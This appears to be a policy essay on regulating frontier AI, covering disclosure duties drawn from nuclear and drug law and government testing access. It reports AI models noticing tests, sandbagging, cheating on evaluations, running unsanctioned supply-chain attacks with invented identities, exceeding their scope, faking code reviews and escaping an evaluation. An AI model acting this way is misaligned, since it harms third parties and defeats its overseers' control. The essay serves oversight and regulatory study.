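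The university published its independent measurements in May 2014, which revealed the difference but did not explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. The California regulator tested them again and found little improvement. Regulators then forced an explanation by making clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without one, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015.

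A similar gap between an AI model's behaviour in tests and in use would be weaker evidence of fraud. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found signs of awareness even in models that had completed only the first stage of training. To establish bad faith, an investigator would need records of what the developer knew and which results it discarded.

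Road testing an AI model is also harder. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that takes real conversations, removes the model's last reply and has a new model write a replacement. This is closer to ordinary use than an invented test, but it does not remove every clue that the model is being tested. Even after Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, the models rated conversations Claude had originally written as more like real use than those other models had written. The main obstacle for an outsider is access to the conversations. The West Virginia engineers could get the cars and drive them on public roads without Volkswagen's help, but an AI developer holds most of the records of how people use its model.

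## Legal duties to submit complete and accurate information

Volkswagen explained its emissions results only when regulators threatened to withhold approval, and they made that threat only because outsiders had found a discrepancy. Under a legal duty to submit complete information, a company must disclose unfavourable information without being asked, even if the regulator suspects nothing, and it breaks the law if it does not.

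The duty's effectiveness depends on which information it covers, whether omissions can violate it, what the company must have known to be in violation, whether it continues after approval, who signs the submission and how heavy the penalty is. US nuclear law has rules on all six points, several of which came from a dispute about the rock under a Virginia power station.

### The fault at North Anna

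Between 1968 and 1973 the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sought permission to build four reactors at North Anna. In 1970 a local geology professor told the company's engineer at the site that he saw signs of serious faulting. The engineer did not see why this mattered and did not tell his superiors. In April 1973 VEPCO began its own study of the fault. About a week later it filed a safety analysis report stating that faulting at the site "is neither known nor is it suspected", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975).

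A citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, accused VEPCO of concealment that August. Investigators confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. The government then decided the fault was inactive and harmless and let construction continue.

The Atomic Energy Act allows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revoke a licence or impose a fine for a "material false statement" in an application. In 1975, a licensing board found that Virginia Electric and Power Company had made 12 false statements and fined it $60,000, although the company said it had believed them and all sides eventually accepted this. On appeal within the agency, the NRC's commissioners reduced this to seven statements and $32,500. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their decision in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*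 (1978).

The commissioners had ruled that silence about a matter of major importance to a licensing decision can count as a false statement. VEPCO had failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at hearings and had withheld its geology consultant's reports. If only spoken or written falsehoods had counted, the company could have avoided liability for these omissions.

Information was material if a reasonable NRC staff member should consider it in doing their job. It did not have to change the decision, so the omissions were material even though the fault proved harmless. If materiality depended on the outcome, a company could withhold a bad result and later argue that the regulator would have approved the product anyway.

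VEPCO was also liable without knowing that its statements were false. The licensing board had treated the company as knowing whatever its employees knew, since otherwise it could escape responsibility whenever bad news did not reach senior management. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not excuse a missing test result by showing that the executive who signed the submission did not know about it.

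The court did agree that VEPCO was not liable for an opinion that a consultant sincerely held and had based on adequate investigation. A developer's conclusion that its model is safe enough is also partly an opinion. A completeness duty can require the developer to hand over the results behind that conclusion, though it cannot ensure that the conclusion is correct.

VEPCO had already invested $600 million at North Anna, more than 18,000 times the final fine. The licensing board refused to suspend construction, partly because the public would need the electricity. The Environmental Law Reporter described the money already spent as the obvious reason. An AI authority could face similar pressure if it discovered an omission after a developer had paid to train a model and customers were waiting for it.

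### How 10 CFR 50.9 works

For the next decade the NRC used the term "material false statement" for honest mistakes as well as lies. Most people took it as an accusation of lying, and the agency worried that companies might withhold information for fear of the label. The commissioners decided to reserve the term for the worst cases and write a separate duty for the rest, according to Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1987), a memo from the NRC's secretary with a draft of the new rule.

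*Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything an applicant or licensee gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records the NRC requires them to keep. The company must also tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. This reporting duty lasts as long as the company holds the licence and covers information that more specific reporting rules do not.

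The notification duty has a gap, because a company breaks it only if it has recognised that the information is significant. When critics of the proposed rule warned that cautious companies would flood the agency with reports, the NRC kept the wording, replying that it spared companies from guessing what the agency would consider material. But VEPCO's engineer did not recognise the importance of the professor's warning in 1970, so the duty might not have required the company to pass it on. The other part of the rule would still have applied to the inaccurate report of 1973.

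The NRC planned to look for objective signs that a company had recognised a problem. At an AI developer, these might include a decision to pause training or a message to senior staff about an alarming result.

A company can break 10 CFR 50.9 by accident, but its state of mind affects the punishment. Chilk's draft puts careless disregard for accuracy in the second most serious listed category. An omission also belongs there if the full information would probably have led the NRC to act against the company. If a company promptly corrects a mistake before the NRC relies on it or questions it, the agency normally takes no action. This gives employees a reason to report errors quickly.

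The Atomic Energy Act requires signed applications, and power reactor applicants must make their statements under oath or affirmation. The company remains responsible for what its contractors tell it, but 10 CFR 50.9 does not bind the contractors directly. The NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* describes a petition to extend the duty to vendors and other contractors. RadWaste Monitor reported that the agency ended that effort after finding only one case of safety-significant bad information that an earlier rule had not addressed. AI developers also use contractors to write and grade tests, so a completeness duty for AI would need to make the developer answerable for the contractors' work or cover the contractors separately.

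### False answers about Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The water in its reactor contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. Sixty-nine nozzles passed through the lid of the reactor vessel. In 2001 dangerous cracks were found around the nozzles at a similar plant, and that August the NRC asked operators to describe their past inspections under oath. Operators of high-risk plants also had to justify any plan to run them beyond 31 December without a new inspection. FirstEnergy wanted to delay its inspection until it shut the plant for refuelling in the spring.

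During the previous inspection, in 2000, acid deposits had blocked the camera from five of the 18 inspection holes. An engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, still drafted a reply saying that the company had inspected 95% of the nozzles. A colleague questioned the figure, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When another colleague asked what "majority" meant, he said 90%. The appeals court opinion attached to a motion by the NRC (2010) describes these drafts.

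The NRC relied on FirstEnergy's letters and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the lid. The NRC later said it would have ordered an immediate shutdown if it had known about the leak.

In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). Very little of this was for misleading the regulator. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) attributes $5 million to operating the reactor with a leak, $110,000 to false records and $120,000 to the incomplete and inaccurate answers. The last two amounts were each the legal maximum for a single violation. A frontier AI developer could treat fines of that size as a minor expense.

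FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company made a larger payment to avoid immediate criminal prosecution. Its agreement, described in the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), required $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations. Boeing later made a similar agreement over information its employees had concealed about the 737 MAX.

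The Justice Department said FirstEnergy's financial penalty reflected the revenue it gained by misleading the NRC. Taking back the gain is enough to deter a company only if the company is certain to be caught. If it expects to be caught half the time, the penalty must be at least twice the gain. Investigators looked into FirstEnergy's letters because workers had found the hole. If the lid had been sound, the false inspection figures might never have been discovered.

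A jury also convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager who had helped prepare the answers. The court sentenced him to four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Siemaszko was later convicted, according to World Nuclear News' *Siemaszko found guilty in Davis-Besse case*. The NRC separately banned one person from the industry for five years for deliberately giving inaccurate information.

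The judge instructed Geisen's jury that it could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010) defended this instruction by citing evidence that Geisen knew there was a high probability the information was false or incomplete. An AI executive who suspected that a test had gone badly, and avoided asking about it to sign with a clear conscience, could face the same argument.

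### Late disclosure in the Zolgensma case

US drug law requires an applicant to submit full reports of its investigations into whether a drug is safe and effective. FDA rules also require any other relevant information the applicant has received from any source, in the United States or abroad. A company therefore may not leave out failed trials. After approval, it must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days.

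The FDA can withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. It also adopted an Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after a fraud and bribery scandal involving generic drug makers. Under this policy, if misconduct casts doubt on a company's data, the FDA can stop reviewing the affected applications until the company has checked the data and dealt with the causes. This can cost the company far more than a fine because it may delay several products at once.

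The FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in infants, on 24 May 2019. On 28 June its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the FDA that someone had manipulated data in the application (Dyer, 2019, *Novartis delayed notifying about gene therapy data manipulation until after approval*).

AveXis had known about the altered data since at least 14 March, according to PharmaCompass' *FDA highlights data manipulation concerns with Novartis’ gene therapy drug*. Earlier disclosure might have pushed the FDA's decision on the drug past its target date of 31 May. Novartis said in BioSpace's *Kaspar Brothers Impeded Internal Investigation into Data Manipulation, Novartis Claims* that the altered data mainly concerned when mice in early studies had died. The FDA found no evidence that anyone had changed data from human patients and believed it would have approved the drug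 anyway.

The FDA stressed in a public statement that manufacturers are responsible for submitting complete and accurate information. AveXis dismissed two executives. But the FDA closed the case in March 2020 without regulatory action (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*). It classified its inspection of the company as "Voluntary Action Indicated", leaving AveXis to make its own corrections.

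Withdrawing the drug would have punished sick children for the company's conduct, so the FDA was right to keep it on sale. The case for not penalizing AveXis for the delay is weaker. Under the North Anna test, the information was material even if it would not have changed the decision, because reviewers should have considered it. Novartis later promised to tell the FDA about credible allegations of this kind within five business days, according to *Novartis Pledges 5-Day Response Regarding Future Data Integrity Issues* in Pharma's Almanac. That promise was voluntary, whereas the law requires nuclear licensees to report significant safety information within two working days of identifying it.

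### Finding out which studies exist

The regulators in these cases learned of the omissions with help from a citizens' group at North Anna, from a hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse, and from the company's eventual admission in the case of Zolgensma. They did not find them by comparing the submission with a list of everything the company had done. A regulator that knows which studies a company has started can check whether any are missing from the submission.

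In the United States, a 2007 law requires companies and researchers to register most drug trials beyond phase 1 on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Leading medical journals had already announced that they would not publish trials that researchers failed to register before enrolling patients. The law also generally requires companies and researchers to post the results within a year of collecting the main data, whether or not the drug worked. It allows fines of thousands of dollars a day, but the FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

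European food law has a stricter rule. After a public dispute about the weedkiller glyphosate, the EU decided in 2019 that companies must notify the European Food Safety Authority of studies they commission to support an application, giving the title, scope, laboratory and planned dates before work begins. Laboratories in the EU must also notify the authority, so a company could hide a study done there only if the laboratory broke the law too.

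If a company omits a notified study without a good reason, its application is invalid. It can apply again with the missing study, but the authority waits six months before it starts checking the new application's validity. The company faces a similar wait if it relies on a study it failed to notify. The authority does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For a frontier model, six months could be most of its time as a leading product, so the delay might hurt the developer more than a large fine.

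AI developers could give notice of tests in the same way, and any third-party evaluator could send its own notice. A developer could still run a short test secretly on its own computers, but it would find it harder to avoid giving notice of a training run. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers get permission before training a very large model, and that they supply details of the model, a timeline and estimates of how its capabilities will develop. The authority would then at least know which models existed and could ask about tests on each one.

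Employees would still be the most likely source of information about a secret test. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the AI industry, and California already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government the power to check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with the New York and Illinois laws, which also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires independent audits.

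Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Developers must report most critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

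SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. VEPCO might have avoided liability under such an exception. Leaving out a failed test could make a published summary misleading, but SB 53 imposes no general duty to list every test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

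New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so neither can withhold approval when a report is incomplete.

The EU relies more on direct requests. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model has complied with the law. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and issued its first binding requests that month.

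| | US nuclear rule 50.9 | US drug law | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must disclose | All material information in a submission, plus hazards it later identifies | Full reports of safety and effectiveness studies | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Whatever the Commission requests under Article 91 |
| Can an omission break the law? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it misleads or leaves out a required item | Yes, if it makes an answer incomplete |
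| Fault needed for civil penalties | None, though fault increases the penalty | Depends on the violation | None for a missing report; reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | Intent or negligence |
| Duty after approval or release | Two working days for significant information | 15 days for serious, unexpected side effects | Usually 15 days for critical incidents | Prompt reports of serious incidents for the riskiest models |
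| Strongest sanction on the company | Loss of licence | Loss of approval or a halt to reviews | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but a provider can answer a narrow question completely and still leave out an important result. If the Commission asks only for the tests described in a safety report, it may never learn about tests the report omits. The Commission would do better to ask for every safety test the provider has started on the model, including those it abandoned.

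### A completeness duty for frontier models

A law could apply the nuclear and drug rules to AI by requiring an applicant to submit:

1. a list of every safety test it started on the model or on a checkpoint from the same training run, with reasons for abandoning any of them;
2. all the results, including failed and interrupted runs, together with the prompts, tools, harness and number of attempts;
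3. a list of the checkpoints it tested and an explanation of how each differs from the version it wants to release;
4. every known incident, in testing or internal use, in which the model escaped its controls, deceived its operators or caused serious harm;
5. any new information that materially changes the submission, within two working days of identifying it.

Suppose a checkpoint answers 70% of the questions on a pathogen test correctly, and the final version answers 20% because the developer has trained it to refuse. The 70% result is material because someone who stole the model might be able to undo the refusal training. A run that crashed before the model received a question would usually not be material on its own, but a reviewer would need to know if half the runs had crashed, since that could make the overall score meaningless.

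The head of each testing team could sign for that team's results, and a senior executive could sign for the whole submission after asking each team whether anything was missing. As in the North Anna case, the developer would be responsible, no matter who signed, for what its employees knew.

An authority that approves models could use delay as its main sanction for omissions, as in EU food law, because it would not have to prove intent. Fines based on revenue would suit careless omissions, and prosecution would suit deliberate ones. If a developer deceived the authority repeatedly, the authority could also stop reviewing that developer's other models. Delay would be a weak threat in the United States today, because developers can release models there without permission.

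### Volume, secrecy and self-incrimination

Developers would object that a complete submission could give the authority more material than it can review. If a model went through 10,000 test runs, one reviewer spending five minutes on each would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A developer could also use the volume to hide a bad result. The authority would therefore need a searchable list and a short signed summary of the most serious findings, with the full logs available when a reviewer wanted them. Leaving a dangerous result out of the summary should count as a breach of the duty even if the submitted files included the log.

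Trade secrets are a reason to limit publication, but a regulator can still receive them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information from published documents, provided they keep the full versions for five years. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that if a pesticide company knew the disclosure rules when it submitted its data, disclosure under those rules was not a taking of its property. Some AI test results could help someone build a weapon, so a leak from the regulator might do more harm than the loss of a trade secret. Reviewers could examine those results on the developer's premises or in a secure reading room.

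A developer might also object that the duty forces it to incriminate itself. US companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although individual employees can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. In competition cases, EU courts have let the Commission demand facts and documents but not force companies to admit that they broke the law. A completeness duty could work within that limit, since a reviewer can examine test logs without requiring the developer to admit wrongdoing.

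The harder problem is that a developer may test less if it has to report everything it finds. If it suspects that a model is dangerous, it could decide not to run the test that would prove it. The NRC's leniency toward companies that promptly correct errors helps with mistakes in a submission, but it does not make companies look for new dangers. A developer could comply fully by reporting every result from a testing programme designed to find very little, so an authority would have to require a minimum set of tests and treat a missing test as a reason to refuse approval.

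## What regulators can learn from access to the model

A regulator that doubts a developer's choice of tests has to run its own tests on the model, and what it can learn depends on the access the developer gives it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe three main kinds of access. Black-box access lets testers only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access gives them records of how the developer built and tested it. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had been mostly black-box. Governments have since obtained more access, mainly by asking developers for it.

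### What each level of access can test

| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The product refuses the dangerous requests that testers try | No attacker will find a way round the refusals |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The model lacks the skill for a certain dangerous task | The product on sale is safe, or unsafe |
| Reasoning traces and logs | The model earned its score without cheating | The written reasoning leaves nothing out |
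| Fine-tuning | A dangerous ability is missing, not just hidden | A more skilled attacker could not bring it out |
| Activations and weights | The model does not register a certain fact about its user | The model has no faults of a kind nobody has looked for |
| Staff and records | The developer submitted every test it ran | The model will behave well in a situation nobody tested |

An authority that sends ordinary queries uses the model as a customer would. UK AISI's testers use such queries to look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but every system they tested still had some weakness, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

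Testers can prove that a model has a fault by querying it, but no finite number of queries can prove that it has none. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, testers can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. If users made ten million such requests, up to 10,000 could still succeed. Attackers also do not pick requests at random. Casper and colleagues point out that some successful attacks are nonsensical-looking strings of text that a human tester would rarely think to type.

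*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum for any audit, because they give concrete evidence about the actual system and carry less risk than deeper access. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong for a frontier model, which may detect that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the operators was.

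Testers also cannot tell from an ordinary query whether a model lacks an ability or its classifier blocked the answer, so they ask for a version with the safeguards off. In December 2026 UK AISI published the results of such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

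This disproves a claim that the model could not break into a defended network without help. It does not show what a criminal could do with the product on sale, which has safeguards, or against a company whose staff are watching for intruders, since Zero Energy had no such staff. UK AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because Sol might have done better with a higher limit on computing power. UK AISI has found that raising this limit changes the capability that a test measures.

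Reasoning traces and logs show how a model got its result. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who saw only the final answers might count some attempts that involved cheating as successes. Logs can also help an authority check the developer's monitoring, and UK AISI has tried to get past the internal monitors of several companies. But a trace is weak evidence of good intentions. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how the models had reached them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating.

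Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Researchers have used it, with a small number of harmful examples, to undo almost all of the safety training of large language models, so a developer's argument is weak if it relies on refusals to protect the public from a stolen model. Fine-tuning can also reveal weaknesses in safeguards that seem more robust than refusals. In October 2026 UK AISI examined protein models whose makers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning might undo it.

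A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 UK AISI compared ten ways of detecting it. One team trained models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Further training reliably restored the hidden ability, even with only one correct example. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

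Testers with access to a model's weights can mount stronger attacks. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use software to search for the most harmful inputs. When Casper and colleagues wrote, attackers had found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on openly available models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

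White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a developer claims that its model does not adjust its answers to suit the user's politics. A tester limited to queries can only collect answers that show no sign of it. A tester with access to the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot adjust its answers to them. This inference depends on how good the classifier is, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, three kinds of detector missed a signal that should have been easy to find.

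Even with a full copy of the weights, an authority could not tell how many tests the developer had abandoned, or reliably tell whether it had trained the model on the test questions. To find out, the authority needs the developer's documents and access to its staff. An inspector who had interviewed VEPCO's engineer at North Anna might have heard about the geology professor's warning three years before the company filed its false report. Staff can also save testers a lot of time, because developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an outsider without their code has to start again. An authority with a month to spend would probably learn more from a version of the model without safeguards and the developer's test records than from weights that its staff had no time to study.

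### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra that was directly relevant to one of OpenAI's safety claims. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulated environment, with the cyber classifiers off, and checked whether it attacked anything outside the task's scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people will install) in 29.2% of its runs, whereas Sol did so in only 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

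Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. UK AISI could read the model's reasoning, and in some of these cases the model had noted that the reply was probably automated. A tester who had seen only the messages might have blamed the vague reply.

OpenAI had described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true, because the tests used different tasks. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model could score lower just by failing. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since UK AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol. The institute said its main limitation was that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. The 29.2% is therefore a poor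 estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, where classifiers are meant to block it. But without access to the model, the British government would have had only OpenAI's more favourable comparison.

Tests like this can cause harm. In July UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations, which covered seven models and 122 runs, had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. One agent submitted code containing a hidden attack to a real software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it. The programmer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that set-up.

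UK AISI said that mistakes in some tasks had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere. But Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. Anyone who asks for a model without safeguards takes over the developer's job of containing it. Earlier in the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic had each either failed at that job or disclosed that they had.

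### Access by agreement in the United States

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

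If CAISI did all this work after August 2024, it finished about two evaluations a month, a respectable pace for a small body. But outsiders cannot tell how thorough the evaluations were. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A bill in the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar centre by statute.

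In June 2026 President Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by its August deadline.

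The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify for this review.

Keeping the benchmarks classified prevents developers from training their models to pass them. But, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and the public cannot comment on it. Errors are a greater worry. OpenAI could show that many SWE-bench problems were faulty because it could examine them, and readers know about the router mistake in Zero Energy because UK AISI published it. If a classified benchmark contained a similar mistake, a developer that disputed its score could not repeat the test. A second government body with security clearance could rerun a sample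 of the tests. UK AISI and CAISI already evaluate some models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.

A developer can decline to take part in either US arrangement, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline. A developer that expected a bad result would have the most reason to refuse. Voluntary access may also make testers cautious, because embarrassing a developer over one model could lose them its cooperation on the next. The government can apply pressure without a licensing law, as the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) even describes the administration's current approach as de facto approval before release. But informal pressure gives the developer no published standard to meet and the authority no settled right to a particular kind of access.

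### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which software uses a model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives the Commission misleading information.

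The wording is broad enough to support requests to fine-tune a model or inspect its activations, though a provider might argue that a less intrusive method would do. In each request, the Commission must give its reasons and set a period for providing access. The power isn't tied to a release date, so the Commission can evaluate a model long after launch, when evidence from ordinary use is available. This also means it might not examine a dangerous model until millions of people have started using it.

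### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would make review before release compulsory in the United States. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do this before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

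Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The NSA has 30 days, until 31 March, to review it and can extend the review by another 30, to 30 April. If it finishes in time and recommends changes, the developer generally has to make them before deploying the model. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

If the NSA misses the deadline, the public bears the uncertainty, as it did under the 1938 drug law, which also allowed 60 days. The deadline also gives a developer with a doubtful model a reason to answer questions slowly. If the developer took three weeks to answer, the agency could lose a third of its review time, even with an extension. The bill calls for Commerce Department regulations, which might reduce the problem by starting the clock only when a submission is complete and stopping it while the developer owes an answer, much as in reactor licensing.

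Without the deadline, an agency could block a model indefinitely by never reaching a decision, and it would not have to defend a refusal. A better compromise would let the NSA extend the review again if it stated in writing what it still needed to find out, and would let the developer challenge the extension in court.

The NSA's workload would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. If five developers each submitted four versions a year, the agency would have two or three reviews under way at any time. That looks manageable if reviewers only run simple queries. It would be much harder if they wanted to fine-tune each model, since developers themselves take a long time to find the right settings. The value of the reviews would depend on whether "access" under the regulations included a version without safeguards.

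The list of capabilities also leaves out part of the danger. UK AISI's most worrying finding about Astra was about actions the model took without permission, and a review limited to how it could help criminals might not have looked for those. A review before release also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped from one of the company's internal evaluations.

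An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would impose stronger sanctions. It would require developers to give a Department of Energy programme detailed information on training and model architecture. No developer could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to congress.wiki.

### Leaks and late changes

Compulsory access would give governments more of the developers' secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Stealing a frontier model's weights from the NSA would do the same damage as stealing them from the developer, and each additional copy gives thieves another place to try.

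Casper and colleagues describe several ways to examine a model without copying it. Testers could send their programs through an API that runs them on the developer's computers and returns only the results. They could also develop a test on a mock model and have the developer run it on the real one. The API would need careful limits, because certain combinations of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. For unrestricted access, inspectors could work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. These methods protect the weights, but the developer's computers still produce the results, so an authority that suspected fraud would want to verify that it was testing the right model.

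Even if the developer is honest, the authority may test a different model from the one that goes on sale. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The reply was fair because the test had not measured those safeguards, but it shows how easily a developer can answer a bad result by saying that the product has changed. An authority could require the developer to register a digital fingerprint of the weights it submitted, so that anyone with access to the released weights could check whether they matched. If they did not, the developer would have to list the changes, and the authority would repeat any tests they might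 affect.

Repeating tests and replacing those that have become too easy both take time. UK AISI had expected to use Zero Energy for several months, but the models beat it on their first try. Evaluators who worked inside a developer throughout training would have more time to prepare. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published in early December, would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

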